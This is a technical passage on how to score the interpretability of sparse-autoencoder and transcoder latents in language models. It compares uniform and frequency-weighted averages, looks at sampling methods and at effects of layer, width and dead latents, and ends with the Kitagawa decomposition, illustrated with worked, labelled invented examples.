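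Scoring the same latents again with longer passages and more similar negatives would show how much the decline in scores with frequency depends on the test. It would also help to score latents from a randomised model. If those scores fell just as steeply, the decline would be poor evidence about anything the trained model had learned.

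## Should a latent that fires more often count for more?

Frequent latents tend to score worse than rare ones, so a dictionary's average score depends on whether latents count equally, as in the uniform average, or in proportion to their firing frequency, as in the *frequency-weighted average*. If $y_i$ is the score of latent $i$, either a yes/no label or a graded score, the two averages are

$$\bar y = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i \qquad\qquad \bar y_f = \frac{\sum_i f_i\, y_i}{\sum_i f_i}$$

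The second is the expected score of the latent responsible for a firing picked at random from a text. Over $T$ tokens, latent $i$ fires $f_iT$ times and all latents together fire $T\sum_j f_j$ times. A random firing therefore belongs to latent $i$ with probability $f_i/\sum_j f_j$, and weighting each latent's score by this probability gives $\bar y_f$.

Picking a random token and then one of its active latents differs slightly from picking a random firing, because it is more likely to select firings on tokens with few active latents. The two procedures are equivalent for TopK dictionaries if every token has exactly $k$ active latents.

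The gap between the averages is

$$\bar y_f - \bar y = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f, y)}{\bar f}$$

which is the earlier formula for the bias of an unequal draw, with firing frequency as the chance of selection. If scores had no correlation with frequency, the choice of average wouldn't matter.

Most evaluations weight all latents equally without presenting this as a choice, as Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out.

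### The case for weighting

Smith and colleagues argue for weighting latents by how often they fire, because someone who runs the language model on a typical prompt and looks at the active latents would like them to be interpretable. An uninterpretable latent that fires constantly hinders the user far more often than one that almost never fires, but the uniform average gives both the same weight.

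They illustrate this with a deliberately bad dictionary. Most of its latents are trivial to explain because each detects one specific bigram, a pair of adjacent tokens. The few other latents, one for each entry of the activation vector, reconstruct the rest of the activation.

Suppose the vector has 4,000 entries and the dictionary has 131,000 latents, so 127,000 of them detect bigrams. If all of these are interpretable and none of the others are, the uniform average is 97%. But each token completes only one bigram, so at most one bigram latent fires on it. If the other 4,000 latents fire on every token, the weighted average is at most 0.025%.

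Anyone who checked this dictionary's L0 would see the problem immediately, because about 4,000 latents are active on every token. A dictionary with an ordinary L0 can have a milder version of the same problem. Example dictionary A has 10,000 latents in three groups (it is unrelated to the dictionary A in the earlier table of training leftovers):

| Firing frequency | Latents | Interpretable latents | Firings per token | Interpretable firings per token |
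|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 6,000 | 5,400 (90%) | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 3,500 | 2,625 (75%) | 3.5 | 2.63 |
| 10% | 500 | 100 (20%) | 50 | 10 |
| Whole dictionary | 10,000 | 8,125 (81%) | 54.1 | 13.17 (24%) |

The uniform average is 81% and the weighted average is 24%. The 500 frequent latents are 5% of the dictionary but produce 92% of its firings, so the weighted average is close to the 20% average for those latents.

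The correlation between label and frequency in this dictionary is only −0.36, but it produces a 57-point gap because the standard deviation of the frequencies is about four times their mean.

### Why a uniform sample estimates the weighted average badly

A researcher who has already rated a uniform sample might simply weight the scores by frequency afterwards. This works poorly when a few latents have most of the weight. Of 100 latents drawn uniformly from dictionary A, about five will be frequent ones, and the result depends almost entirely on those five. If the sample has exactly five and the other groups match their true shares, these are the possible estimates:

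| Interpretable latents among the five | Chance | Estimated weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 6% |
| 1 | 41% | 24% |
| 2 | 20% | 43% |
| 3 or more | 6% | 61% or higher |

A smaller sample can be more misleading. A sample of 30 latents will include none of the frequent ones 21% of the time, and the estimate will then be about 77% instead of 24%. The researcher would not be able to tell from the scores that this had happened.

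The effective sample size shows how much precision the weights cost. For a sample with weights $w_i$, a standard approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights this is just $n$. With very unequal weights it approaches the number of latents that have most of the weight. A sample of 100 that matches dictionary A's make-up has 60, 35 and 5 latents from the three groups, so

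$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(60\times 0.0001 + 35\times 0.001 + 5\times 0.1)^2}{60\times 0.0001^2 + 35\times 0.001^2 + 5\times 0.1^2} = \frac{0.2927}{0.0500} \approx 5.8$$

The weighted average of the 100 ratings has an effective sample size of about six and a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The researcher would have to rate about 1,700 latents to get an effective sample size of 100.

### Drawing latents in proportion to frequency

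Selecting latent $i$ with probability $f_i/\sum_j f_j$ on each draw solves this problem. The plain average of the sampled scores then estimates $\bar y_f$ directly, and every rating gets full weight. For dictionary A, 100 such draws give a standard error of 4.3 points.

Sampling latents in proportion to how often they fire requires the firing frequency of every latent. Counting firings takes little work compared with rating, because it only involves running the language model and the dictionary on text. The researcher can then draw latents using the frequencies as weights, or pick random firings from a stored record and rate the latents that fired.

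The same latent may be drawn more than once. It needs only one rating, but its score must be counted in the average each time it is drawn, because dropping the repeats would give latents that fire often too little weight. In dictionary A, 100 draws would select about 92 different latents.

A proportional sample estimates the uniform average as poorly as a uniform sample estimates the weighted one. The rarest group makes up 60% of the dictionary, but on average only one of the 100 draws would come from it. Weighting each draw by $1/f_i$ would correct for this on average but leave an effective sample size of about three. A study that needs both averages has to divide its ratings between rare and frequent latents.

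Weighting by frequency makes the excluded latents matter much less. Dead latents get no weight, so it makes no difference whether they count as failures, and latents with too few examples to rate get very little. In the earlier made-up dictionary of 100,000 latents, those that fired at most 200 times were 30% of the dictionary but only 0.3% of its firings. Without ratings for them, the uniform average could fall anywhere in a 30-point range, but the weighted average could vary by only 0.3 points.

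### Two comparisons that changed

Smith and colleagues scored their dictionaries with both averages. The equally weighted scores showed no clear pattern. Gated and TopK SAEs did slightly better at a given L0, and both versions of JumpReLU did slightly worse.

When latents were weighted by how often they fire, the JumpReLU version with the new penalty on frequent latents tended to beat the standard one, and Gated SAEs scored best at low L0. Nearly all the dictionaries scored lower as L0 rose, except those with the new penalty, whose scores began to rise again at high L0. Smith and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

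The weighted average also gives some evidence on their worry that the penalty merely splits uninterpretable latents into rarer ones. Suppose a latent that fires on 30% of tokens is split into three that each fire on a different third of those tokens, all with the original's score. Neither $\sum f_iy_i$ nor $\sum f_i$ changes, so the weighted average stays the same, and this kind of splitting can't explain the higher weighted scores. Either the dictionaries became more interpretable, or the new latents scored higher on the test only because they were rarer.

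The other comparison, by Quirke and colleagues, is between binary and continuous transcoders. On SmolLM2-135M, the binary ones did at least as well when all latents counted equally, but often did worse when latents were weighted by how often they fire.

Quirke and colleagues expected binary activations to stop a latent from storing unrelated information in its weaker activations. They suspect that this information instead moved into latents that fire very often. By comparison, no latent in the continuous transcoder fired on more than 10% of tokens in the layer whose firing rates they plotted. They don't recommend binary transcoders for most purposes.

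One result on a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, went the other way. These are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four layers:

| Test and weighting | Binary | Continuous |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, equal weights | 0.880 | 0.779 |
| Fuzzing, frequency weights | 0.801 | 0.658 |
| Detection, equal weights | 0.839 | 0.670 |
| Detection, frequency weights | 0.702 | 0.670 |

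Binary transcoders lead in every row, though weighting shrinks their lead on detection from 0.17 to 0.03. These results come from a single training run, whereas those on the smaller model average three. The effect of binary activations may depend on the model, or the difference may be noise.

The weighted scores could well be noisy, because Quirke and colleagues rated only 100 latents per layer. In a dictionary with 32,000 latents and 32 active per token, the firing frequencies of 100 average latents sum to 0.1. A uniform sample would usually miss a latent that fires on half of all tokens, but if the sample included one, it alone would carry over 80% of the weight.

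Adjusting for frequency doesn't always change a result. Tian and colleagues reweighted latents for a different purpose, to make frequencies comparable across dictionaries of different widths, and still found that wider dictionaries have less sensitive latents.

### Objections to frequency weights

How often a latent fires depends on the text, so the weighted average does too. Suppose we run dictionary A on specialised text in which the 3,500 latents in the middle group fire ten times as often. They produce 35 firings per token instead of 3.5. The weighted average rises from 24% to 43% even though the latents and their labels haven't changed, while the uniform average stays at 81%.

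When Smith and colleagues compared ways of adapting SAEs to chat data, their weighted scores gave more influence to latents that are common in chat. They found the scores hard to interpret because the results depended so much on the dataset. This is a good reason to measure frequencies on the kind of text the claim is about, but not to prefer equal weights, because someone who wants to monitor a chatbot should care more about the latents that fire in chats.

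A more serious objection is that frequent latents may be meaningful in ways the scoring test misses. Sun and colleagues found two latents that point in opposite directions and whose combined activation closely tracks the model's uncertainty about the next token. An ordinary rater would probably fail both, and weighting by frequency would make that mistake count heavily.

Suppose all 500 frequent latents in dictionary A were meaningful, but the test had wrongly failed 400 of them. Correcting those errors would raise the weighted average from 24% to 98%, but the uniform average only from 81% to 85%. The weighted average is therefore only as reliable as the scores of the most frequent latents, so researchers should check those latents closely before relying on it.

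### Frequency and importance

Frequency weights also assume that all firings matter equally. We can drop this assumption by giving latent $i$ a weight of $f_i$ times the average size of its firings, or $f_i$ times their average effect on the model's output. The first equals the latent's average activation over all tokens. (It assumes that all the directions $d_i$ have the same length. Otherwise, doubling a latent's activations and halving its direction would leave the reconstruction unchanged but double its weight.)

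Zhang and Wang use a measure close to average activation. A latent's *dominance* is its share of the total activation on a token, averaged over tokens. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs and divided each one's latents into quarters by dominance. For each sampled latent, a language model had to rank three passages by activation strength, using only a written explanation. It got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter, compared with 64.1% for the rest. (Guessing would be right one time in six.)

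The gap persisted when Zhang and Wang matched latents by firing frequency, so frequency alone doesn't explain it. It also varied by type of SAE. The most dominant quarter of latents scored 5.9 points lower than the rest in BatchTopK dictionaries and 5.1 points lower in TopK ones, but Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries showed no significant deficit. Zhang and Wang suggest that the higher L0 of those two types might be the reason.

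These gaps are much smaller than the one in dictionary A. Giving all the weight to the most dominant quarter would lower the average only from about 63.5% to 61.8%. The average could change more only if the few most dominant latents score much worse than the rest of their quarter. That could matter, since the ten most frequent latents account for 7.8% of activation in the median SAE and over 30% in some.

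Activation size is also an imperfect guide to importance. *Beyond Input Activations* (2025) compares rankings of latents by activation and by gradient, which estimates how sensitive the output is to each latent. The two rankings often differed, and a high activation did not reliably indicate influence on the output.

If the question is about influence, researchers can remove each latent and measure the change in the model's predictions. They usually measure this at the token where the latent fires most strongly, but that token depends on the dictionary. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B from the same starting point, so that their latents corresponded. Between any two dictionaries, only 13.9% of corresponding latents fired most strongly at the same token. Adding up a latent's effects over all the tokens in a text, as Marks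 and colleagues do for some of their data, avoids having to choose one.

Noël also compared the rarest tenth of a trained dictionary's latents with latents of similar frequency in an untrained one. The trained latents had about 0.7 times the effect of the untrained ones, but 1.7 times the effect per unit of change to the activation vector. Frequency did not predict this per-unit effect in either dictionary. The comparison involved only 75 latents, but it suggests that the average firing of a frequent latent doesn't have an especially large effect for the size of the change it makes. A frequent latent can still have a large total effect because it fires so often.

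An experiment by Quirke and colleagues supports weighting latents by how often they fire, at least in one binary transcoder. They sorted its latents by fuzzing score and divided them into groups with about the same total number of firings. Removing each group raised the language model's loss by nearly the same amount, except for two groups with very high scores, which had larger effects. In that transcoder, weighting latents by their effect on loss would therefore give an average score similar to or slightly higher than weighting by frequency. Ordinary dictionaries might behave differently because their firings vary in strength.

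Weighting latents by their effect on a particular task can raise the average interpretability rating. Marks and colleagues selected latents for their effect on two tasks, and these got higher ratings than random ones. A dictionary's average can therefore be lower than its uniform average when we weight by frequency, and higher when we weight by effect on one task.

### Matching the average to the question

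| Weight of each latent | What the average describes |
|---|---|
| Equal | A latent picked at random from the dictionary |
| Firing frequency | A firing picked at random from the text |
| Average activation | A unit of activation picked at random from the text |
| Effect on loss | The share of the latents' summed effects on loss that comes from interpretable ones |

Equal weights suit a researcher who wants to know how many understandable concepts a dictionary contains, because a concept that appears once in a million tokens then counts as much as one that appears on every page. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes such a count, drawing 1,000 latents uniformly from each complete dictionary and keeping all of them in the denominator. A latent passes if a stable concept explains at least six of ten strong examples and no simple surface pattern does. The dictionary trained with the paper's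 new method scored 34.8%, compared with 17.2% for a BatchTopK dictionary.

Weighting latents by how often they fire suits someone who reads the latents active on a piece of text, for example to monitor a model. With dictionary A, this person would see about 54 active latents per token and understand 13 of them. Someone who picked latents at random from the same dictionary would understand four out of five.

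Someone who wants to explain why the model gave a particular answer needs to weight each latent by its measured effect on that answer. Neither 81% nor 24% is an estimate of how much of that explanation they could understand.

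## Does interpretability depend on the layer and on the dictionary's width?

A result for one dictionary may not carry over to a dictionary trained on a different layer or at a different width. In GPT-2 Small, latents seem to get harder to interpret with depth, but the pattern is different in another model. Wider dictionaries tend to do slightly better on automated tests, perhaps largely because their latents fire less often.

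### The twelve layers of GPT-2 Small

The shares that Kissane and colleagues found by rating about 30 latents per layer run from 60% in layer 8 to 97% in layers 0, 2 and 4. Samples this small would vary even if every layer were equally interpretable. A *chi-squared test* compares the variation with what chance alone would produce:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{l} \frac{n\,(\hat p_l - \bar p)^2}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

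Here $\hat p_l$ is the share in layer $l$, $\bar p$ is the average share and $n$ is the number of latents per layer. With $n = 30$ and $\bar p = 0.8$, the statistic is 31.7. If all twelve layers had the same true share, it would average 11 (its degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of layers). It would reach 31.7 in only about one in 1,000 studies, so the true share almost certainly differs between layers.

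It is much harder to say which layers differ. Fisher's exact test, which works for small samples, finds a difference at the 5% level in only 10 of the 66 pairs of layers, and none of the ten remains significant after Holm's correction. The most extreme contrast, between layer 8 and any of the three layers at 97%, has a p-value of 0.001, just above Holm's strictest threshold of 0.0008.

Most of the variation fits a steady decline with depth. A straight line fitted to the twelve shares falls by 2.6 percentage points per layer, from 94% in layer 0 to 66% in layer 11. The line accounts for 17.6 of the 31.7, and the remaining 14.0 is consistent with chance on 10 degrees of freedom (p ≈ 0.17). The first six layers average 89% and the last six 71%, a gap of 18 points (95% interval roughly 10 to 26).

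The dictionaries also differ in other ways, however. L0 runs from 3 to 21, and the dictionaries for layers 5 and 7 are twice as wide as the others. The mean firing frequency, L0 divided by width, therefore varies by a factor of seven:

| Layer | L0 | Width | Mean firing frequency | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 24,576 | 0.012% | 97% |
| 1 | 20 | 24,576 | 0.081% | 87% |
| 2 | 16 | 24,576 | 0.065% | 97% |
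| 3 | 15 | 24,576 | 0.061% | 77% |
| 4 | 15 | 24,576 | 0.061% | 97% |
| 5 | 20 | 49,152 | 0.041% | 80% |
| 6 | 19 | 24,576 | 0.077% | 77% |
| 7 | 19 | 49,152 | 0.039% | 70% |
| 8 | 20 | 24,576 | 0.081% | 60% |
| 9 | 21 | 24,576 | 0.085% | 77% |
| 10 | 16 | 24,576 | 0.065% | 80% |
| 11 | 8 | 24,576 | 0.033% | 63% |

Frequency can't be the whole explanation. Layers 0 and 11 have the lowest mean frequencies, yet one is among the most interpretable layers and the other among the least. Dropping the four unusual dictionaries (layers 0, 5, 7 and 11) leaves eight with the same width and an L0 between 15 and 21. Among these, the share still falls by 2.1 points per layer (p ≈ 0.009).

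That p-value is somewhat too low, because the layers were chosen after the results were known. The comparison also matches layers only on mean frequency, so one layer could still have a greater number of dense latents than another. Even so, the decline with depth doesn't seem to be a by-product of L0 or width.

One likely reason is that latents in early layers respond to simpler things. Kissane and colleagues examined the ten latents most closely tied to each of the model's 144 attention heads. In layers 0 to 3 they mostly found latents for single tokens, pairs of tokens and other points of syntax. Latents in layers 4 to 9 represented more complex concepts, and those in the last layers were less abstract again. Cho and colleagues counted single-word latents in the same model and found nearly all of them in the first layer, which fits this pattern.

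However, simplicity doesn't explain why layer 11 scored so low. The raters expected to miss some abstract patterns, and the middle layers would have had more of these, which could also account for part of the decline.

### Other models and other tests

No common pattern with depth holds across models and tests:

| Study | Model and place | Test | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, attention output | Human rating | Falls |
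| Gao and colleagues | GPT-2 Small, residual stream | Token-pattern explanations | Early layers are easier |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, residual stream | Fuzzing and detection | Rises over the first few layers, then stays flat |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, residual stream | Explaining effects on the output | Rises |

(The *residual stream* is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.)

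Gao and colleagues' comparison is the best controlled of the four, because every dictionary has 32,768 latents and allows 32 to be active on each token. The mean firing frequency is therefore about 0.1% in every layer. Their explanations are short sequences of tokens with wildcards, rather than sentences. A program finds the shortest stretch of text that still makes the latent fire, then checks which tokens can be replaced without stopping the latent from firing. It builds each explanation from up to 16 activating examples and uses another 16 to measure recall.

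Such a test favours early layers because it can capture patterns like "the word *stop* after *don't*" but not "sarcasm". Gao and colleagues also measured how well single latents detect known concepts, such as the sentiment of a review, and later layers did better. Their results agree with the human ratings of the same model but mainly show that early latents follow simpler token patterns.

In Gemma 2 9B, the earliest layers have the lowest scores. Paulo and colleagues plotted the median score of about 300 latents per layer, from dictionaries with 131,000 latents. If scores vary about as much within each layer as they do overall, each median has a margin of error of roughly 2 points. L0 doesn't explain the early layers' low scores. Layers 0 and 13 both have an L0 of 30. The first three layers all have L0s below the average of 43, so their latents fire more rarely and should, if anything, have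 scored higher.

The explanations could be at fault instead. One latent in layer 8 fires on words containing "buff", including "buffet", "Buffy" and "rebuffs". When the explaining model was given only the strongest activations, its explanation described the concept of a buffer and scored 80% on fuzzing. When it was given examples from the whole range of activations, its explanation also mentioned "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 95%. A language model that focuses on meaning can miss a spelling pattern, and such patterns may be more common in early layers. But Paulo and colleagues don't test this possibility, and they generally used the wider range of examples, which worked well here.

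The last row of the table comes from a test of a latent's effects. Paulo and colleagues added the latent to the model's activations, had the model generate a few words, and measured whether those words made the latent's explanation more predictable to another language model. Scores rose towards the end of the network, probably because late layers are closer to the output. So even within one model, whether late latents are easier to understand depends on whether the test measures what activates them or what effects they have.

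Interpretability also depends slightly on the place within a layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, dictionaries of the residual stream had median scores of 81% on fuzzing and 83% on detection, compared with 79% on both tests for dictionaries of MLP outputs.

In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released dictionaries for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They reproduce human ratings and automated scores for layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model, but group them by type of SAE, and saw little difference between the types. Splitting the same ratings by layer would show whether human ratings, like the results of the automated tests, are about the same for this model's middle and late layers.

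### Wider dictionaries have rarer latents

Because the mean firing frequency is L0$/M$, doubling the width at a fixed L0 halves it. This is what happens with an L0 of 50:

| Width | Mean firing frequency | Tokens per firing | Tokens needed for 140 firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31% | 328 | 46,000 |
| 131,072 | 0.038% | 2,621 | 367,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.005% | 20,972 | 2.9 million |

The last column gives the requirement for a latent of average frequency, based on the number of activating passages that Paulo and colleagues needed to explain and score a latent. Most latents are rarer than average.

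Measurements suggest that the mean firing frequency falls because latents generally fire less often in wider dictionaries, not just because training adds a large group of very rare ones. Lieberum and colleagues plotted firing frequencies in six dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with widths from 16,384 to 524,288 and an L0 of about 50. Most of the distribution moved towards lower frequencies as width increased, although a cluster of extremely frequent latents remained. In GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues also found that the most common frequency falls as width rises at a fixed L0.

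Part of this shift comes from *feature splitting*, in which one latent in a narrow dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a wider one. A latent for mathematics might become separate latents for algebra, geometry and statistics, each firing less often than the original.

Comparing widths at fixed L0 therefore also compares frequencies. Since frequent latents tend to score worse, we would expect the uniform average to rise with width even if width had no effect on latents of a given frequency. A large group of uninterpretable rare latents would instead lower the average.

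### Automated scores and width

Automated scores do rise slightly with width in Paulo and colleagues' data. These are medians for dictionaries of Gemma 2 9B, with the range of the middle half of latents in brackets:

| Width | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| About 16,000 | 73% (63% to 83%) | 70% (59% to 79%) |
| About 131,000 | 76% (67% to 86%) | 74% (63% to 85%) |

The study used more than 500 latents. If each median comes from about 500 latents, the differences of 3 and 4 points have margins of error of a little over 2 points. The differences are probably real but small compared with the spread within either dictionary.

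They may be weak evidence about width itself. Averaged over all layers, L0 is similar in the two sets of residual-stream dictionaries (39 for the narrow ones and 43 for the wide ones), so the mean firing frequency falls from 0.24% in the narrow ones to 0.033% in the wide ones. The balanced test described earlier favours rare latents. If firings are independent, a latent with the narrow dictionaries' mean frequency fires in 7.3% of 32-token passages, and one with the wide dictionaries' mean fires in 1.1%. An explanation twice as broad as it should be would then score 96.1% on detection for the more frequent latent and 99.5% for the rarer one. This 3.4-point advantage is close to the measured gap of 4 points. The real advantage is probably smaller, because most latents fire less often than the mean, but it could still account for much of the gap.

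Any minimum number of firings also excludes fewer latents from the narrow dictionary. Paulo and colleagues state a cutoff of 200 firings only for their tests of effects on the output, but scoring latents on 100 activating passages excludes many of the same latents.

Gao and colleagues found a clearer effect of width with token-pattern explanations in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. Latents were easiest to explain in dictionaries with many latents in total and few active on each token. Both properties lower the mean frequency, so we would expect this result if only frequency mattered.

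Frequency can strongly affect such a test. One of their dictionaries has only 2,048 latents, with 512 active at a time, so its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens. These latents were easy to explain because many of them fire almost everywhere, so a pattern that matches nearly any text predicts them well.

When the team instead scored written explanations for 400 random latents per dictionary, they found it "hard to read off trends", except that the scores partly distinguished the very dense dictionaries. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two such dictionaries' mean scores has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the team could easily have missed a modest effect of width.

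In another test, they replaced each latent's activations with the ones its token pattern predicted, rebuilt the activation vector from these, and measured how well GPT-2 Small then predicted text. Larger and sparser dictionaries gave better predictions. Instead of averaging over latents, this test gives more weight to those that fire often, and it penalises explanations that are too broad, so the benefit of width doesn't come only from counting many rare latents. But larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better even before this replacement, which could account for some of the improvement.

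Tian and colleagues cite SAEBench (2025), the benchmark described earlier, for the finding that greater width generally improves interpretability. SAEBench uses the same kind of automated score, so the same caution about frequency applies.

Gao and colleagues expect high scores for overly broad explanations to become a bigger problem as dictionaries grow and latents become more specific. Their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, had many latents that fired on unrelated text, so width did not guarantee clear meanings. GPT-4 is also far larger than GPT-2 Small, and they found that larger models need wider dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error.

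### Sensitivity falls while scores rise

Sensitivity, or how reliably a latent fires on text like its examples, by contrast falls as dictionaries get wider. Tian and colleagues measured it in 29 dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They drew 2,500 latents from each dictionary, asked a language model to write new passages like those that activate each latent, and counted how often the latent fired on them. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million.

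The two trends are compatible. In *feature absorption*, a general latent doesn't fire where a more specific one fires instead. A latent for mathematics might not fire on algebra because the dictionary has a latent for algebra. Every passage it fires on is about mathematics, so it looks perfectly interpretable to a rater. In the million-latent dictionary that Tian and colleagues studied most closely, 82 of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less.

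The exclusions make the size of the decline uncertain. Tian and colleagues required each latent to have enough examples and to fire reliably on shortened text. This excluded 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a million, leaving about 1,200 and 500 latents per dictionary, respectively. These samples are large enough for a precise average, but that average covers only the latents that met the requirements, about half of the narrower dictionary and a fifth of the wider one. If the excluded latents are less sensitive than the others, the true decline is steeper than the measured one.

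According to Lieberum and colleagues, the dictionaries with a million latents were also trained on more tokens, 16 billion compared with 8 billion for those with 65,000 latents. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that rare latents in much smaller dictionaries were less sensitive after longer training. At a width of 3,072, the rare latents' sensitivity fell from 0.802 after 200,000 tokens to 0.650 after 10 million. It is unclear whether this decline continues over billions of tokens.

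### When most of a wide dictionary is dead

Dead latents can be the largest group in a wide dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead at a width of 1 million, 35% at 4 million and 65% at 34 million. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones.

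Whether the denominator includes dead latents can then decide the outcome of a comparison. Suppose the interpretable share of live latents rises with width, as in these invented figures:

| Width | Dead | Interpretable share of live latents | Interpretable share of all latents | Interpretable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 70% | 69% | 0.7 million |
| 4 million | 35% | 80% | 52% | 2.2 million |
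| 34 million | 65% | 90% | 32% | 10.6 million |

The share of latents that are interpretable rises with width when researchers leave out dead latents, and falls sharply when they count them as failures. The widest dictionary also has about 15 times as many interpretable latents as the narrowest, which neither share shows. If a report gives the number of live latents alongside one share, readers can work out the other share and the number of interpretable latents.

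If the amount of text is fixed, more latents also look dead as width grows. In a sample of 10 million tokens, a latent that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37% chance of not firing, and one that fires once in 30 million has a 72% chance. At a fixed L0, the expected number of firings for a latent of average frequency stays the same only if the amount of text grows in proportion to the width. A test on 10 million tokens at a width of 1 million therefore corresponds to a test on 320 million tokens at a width of 34 million.

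A wide dictionary doesn't have to have this many dead latents. Using the same definition, Gao and colleagues found that only 7% of latents were dead in their 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4. They initialized each latent's encoder direction to match its decoder direction, and added a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error. Without such measures, up to 90% of latents died in their experiments. The share of dead latents therefore reflects the training method as much as the width, and it is easy to confuse the two when comparing dictionaries from different teams.

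### Holding frequency and L0 fixed

Two dictionaries of different widths can't have both the same L0 and the same mean frequency. To separate the effect of width from that of frequency at a fixed L0, researchers have to compare latents from the same frequency band.

Matching latents by firing frequency selects a different part of each dictionary. With an L0 of 50, latents that fire on 0.31% of tokens are average in a dictionary of 16,384. In a dictionary of 1,048,576, at most 1.6% of latents can fire that often, since more would push L0 above 50. A matched comparison therefore compares latents of average frequency in the narrow dictionary with the most frequent few in the wide one, and leaves out most of the latents that the extra width added.

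*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* made a comparison of this kind for sensitivity, using paraphrases of the original text. The experiment crossed three widths with three values of $k$, the number of latents that a TopK dictionary keeps on each token, in layer 8 of GPT-2. With three training runs for each combination, these were the average sensitivities of latents that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs:

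| Factor | Lowest setting | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width (3,072, 6,144 and 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |
| $k$ (32, 64 and 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |

Within this band, width had almost no effect on sensitivity, but raising $k$ from 32 to 128 lowered it by about 15 points. When $k$ is large, many latents score close to the cutoff for staying active, so a small change of wording can push a rare latent out of the active set. At the largest width and $k$, the scores on either side of the cutoff were almost equal in 54% of examples.

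This result conflicts with that of Tian and colleagues, who still found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries after controlling for frequency. But the two studies cover very different ranges: one quadrupled the width of small TopK dictionaries, and the other went from 65,000 latents to a million in JumpReLU dictionaries. Also, latents in a frequency band that starts at 0.5% of tokens are rare only by the standards of a small dictionary. With 65,536 latents and an L0 of 50, the average latent fires on 0.08% of tokens. The effect of width might therefore appear only among much rarer latents, or only in other kinds of SAE.

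None of the studies described here compares widths within a frequency band, so they don't show whether any of the increase in automated scores would remain among latents of similar frequency. Gao and colleagues' grid of dictionaries allows a partial check. A dictionary with 32,768 latents and $k = 32$ has the same mean frequency as one with 131,072 latents and $k = 128$. If frequency alone determined how easy latents are to explain, the two should score about the same. Any gap would have to come from width, $k$ or the spread of frequencies around the mean.

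Lieberum and colleagues' six public dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B would allow the full comparison at a single layer. Telling 80% from 70% in one band would take about 290 yes/no ratings per dictionary, or 580 in total for the narrowest and the widest. Repeating the comparison at an early and a late layer would also test whether the effect of width depends on depth. Gao and colleagues varied the width only in layer 8, so their data can't be used to test this.

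## Can the make-up of a sample create or hide a difference between dictionaries?

Two dictionaries can have different average scores even when latents of any given frequency are equally interpretable in both. This happens if one dictionary has a larger share of its latents at frequencies where scores are low.

Dictionary A, the earlier example with a uniform average of 81%, has mostly rare latents and a few very frequent ones. Dictionaries B and C also have 10,000 latents each and the same interpretable share as A in every frequency band, but they spread their latents differently:

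| Firing frequency | Interpretable share in all three | Share of A's latents | Share of B's latents | Share of C's latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 90% | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 35% | 40% | 65% |
| 10% | 20% | 5% | 20% | 5% |
| **Uniform average** | | 81.25% | 70% | 76.75% |
| **L0** | | 54 | 204 | 57 |

B scores 11 points lower than A, even though a latent from B is just as likely to be interpretable as a latent from A with the same frequency. Someone who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that B's training method makes latents harder to understand.

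### Splitting the difference into two parts

Let $w_{A,b}$ be the share of A's latents that fall in band $b$, and let $y_{A,b}$ be their average score. A's uniform average is then $\sum_b w_{A,b}\,y_{A,b}$, and the difference between A and B is

$$\bar y_A - \bar y_B = \underbrace{\sum_b (w_{A,b}-w_{B,b})\,\frac{y_{A,b}+y_{B,b}}{2}}_{\text{different make-up}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_b (y_{A,b}-y_{B,b})\,\frac{w_{A,b}+w_{B,b}}{2}}_{\text{different scores within bands}}$$

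The equation is exact, because the cross terms cancel when we multiply out the brackets. Demographers call it the Kitagawa decomposition, after the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955. They can use it, for example, to work out how much of the gap between two countries' death rates comes from one having an older population.

For A and B, the second part is zero because the scores within each band are equal. The first part is

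$$0.20\times 90 - 0.05\times 75 - 0.15\times 20 = 11.25 \text{ percentage points}$$

which is the whole gap. (Only the total is meaningful here. A larger share in one band always means a smaller share in another, so the three terms can't be interpreted separately.)

*Standardisation* is a simpler way to make the same adjustment. It asks what B would score if it had A's make-up:

$$\bar y_{B \mid A} = \sum_b w_{A,b}\; y_{B,b}$$

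This gives 81.25%, the same as A's own average, so the gap disappears.

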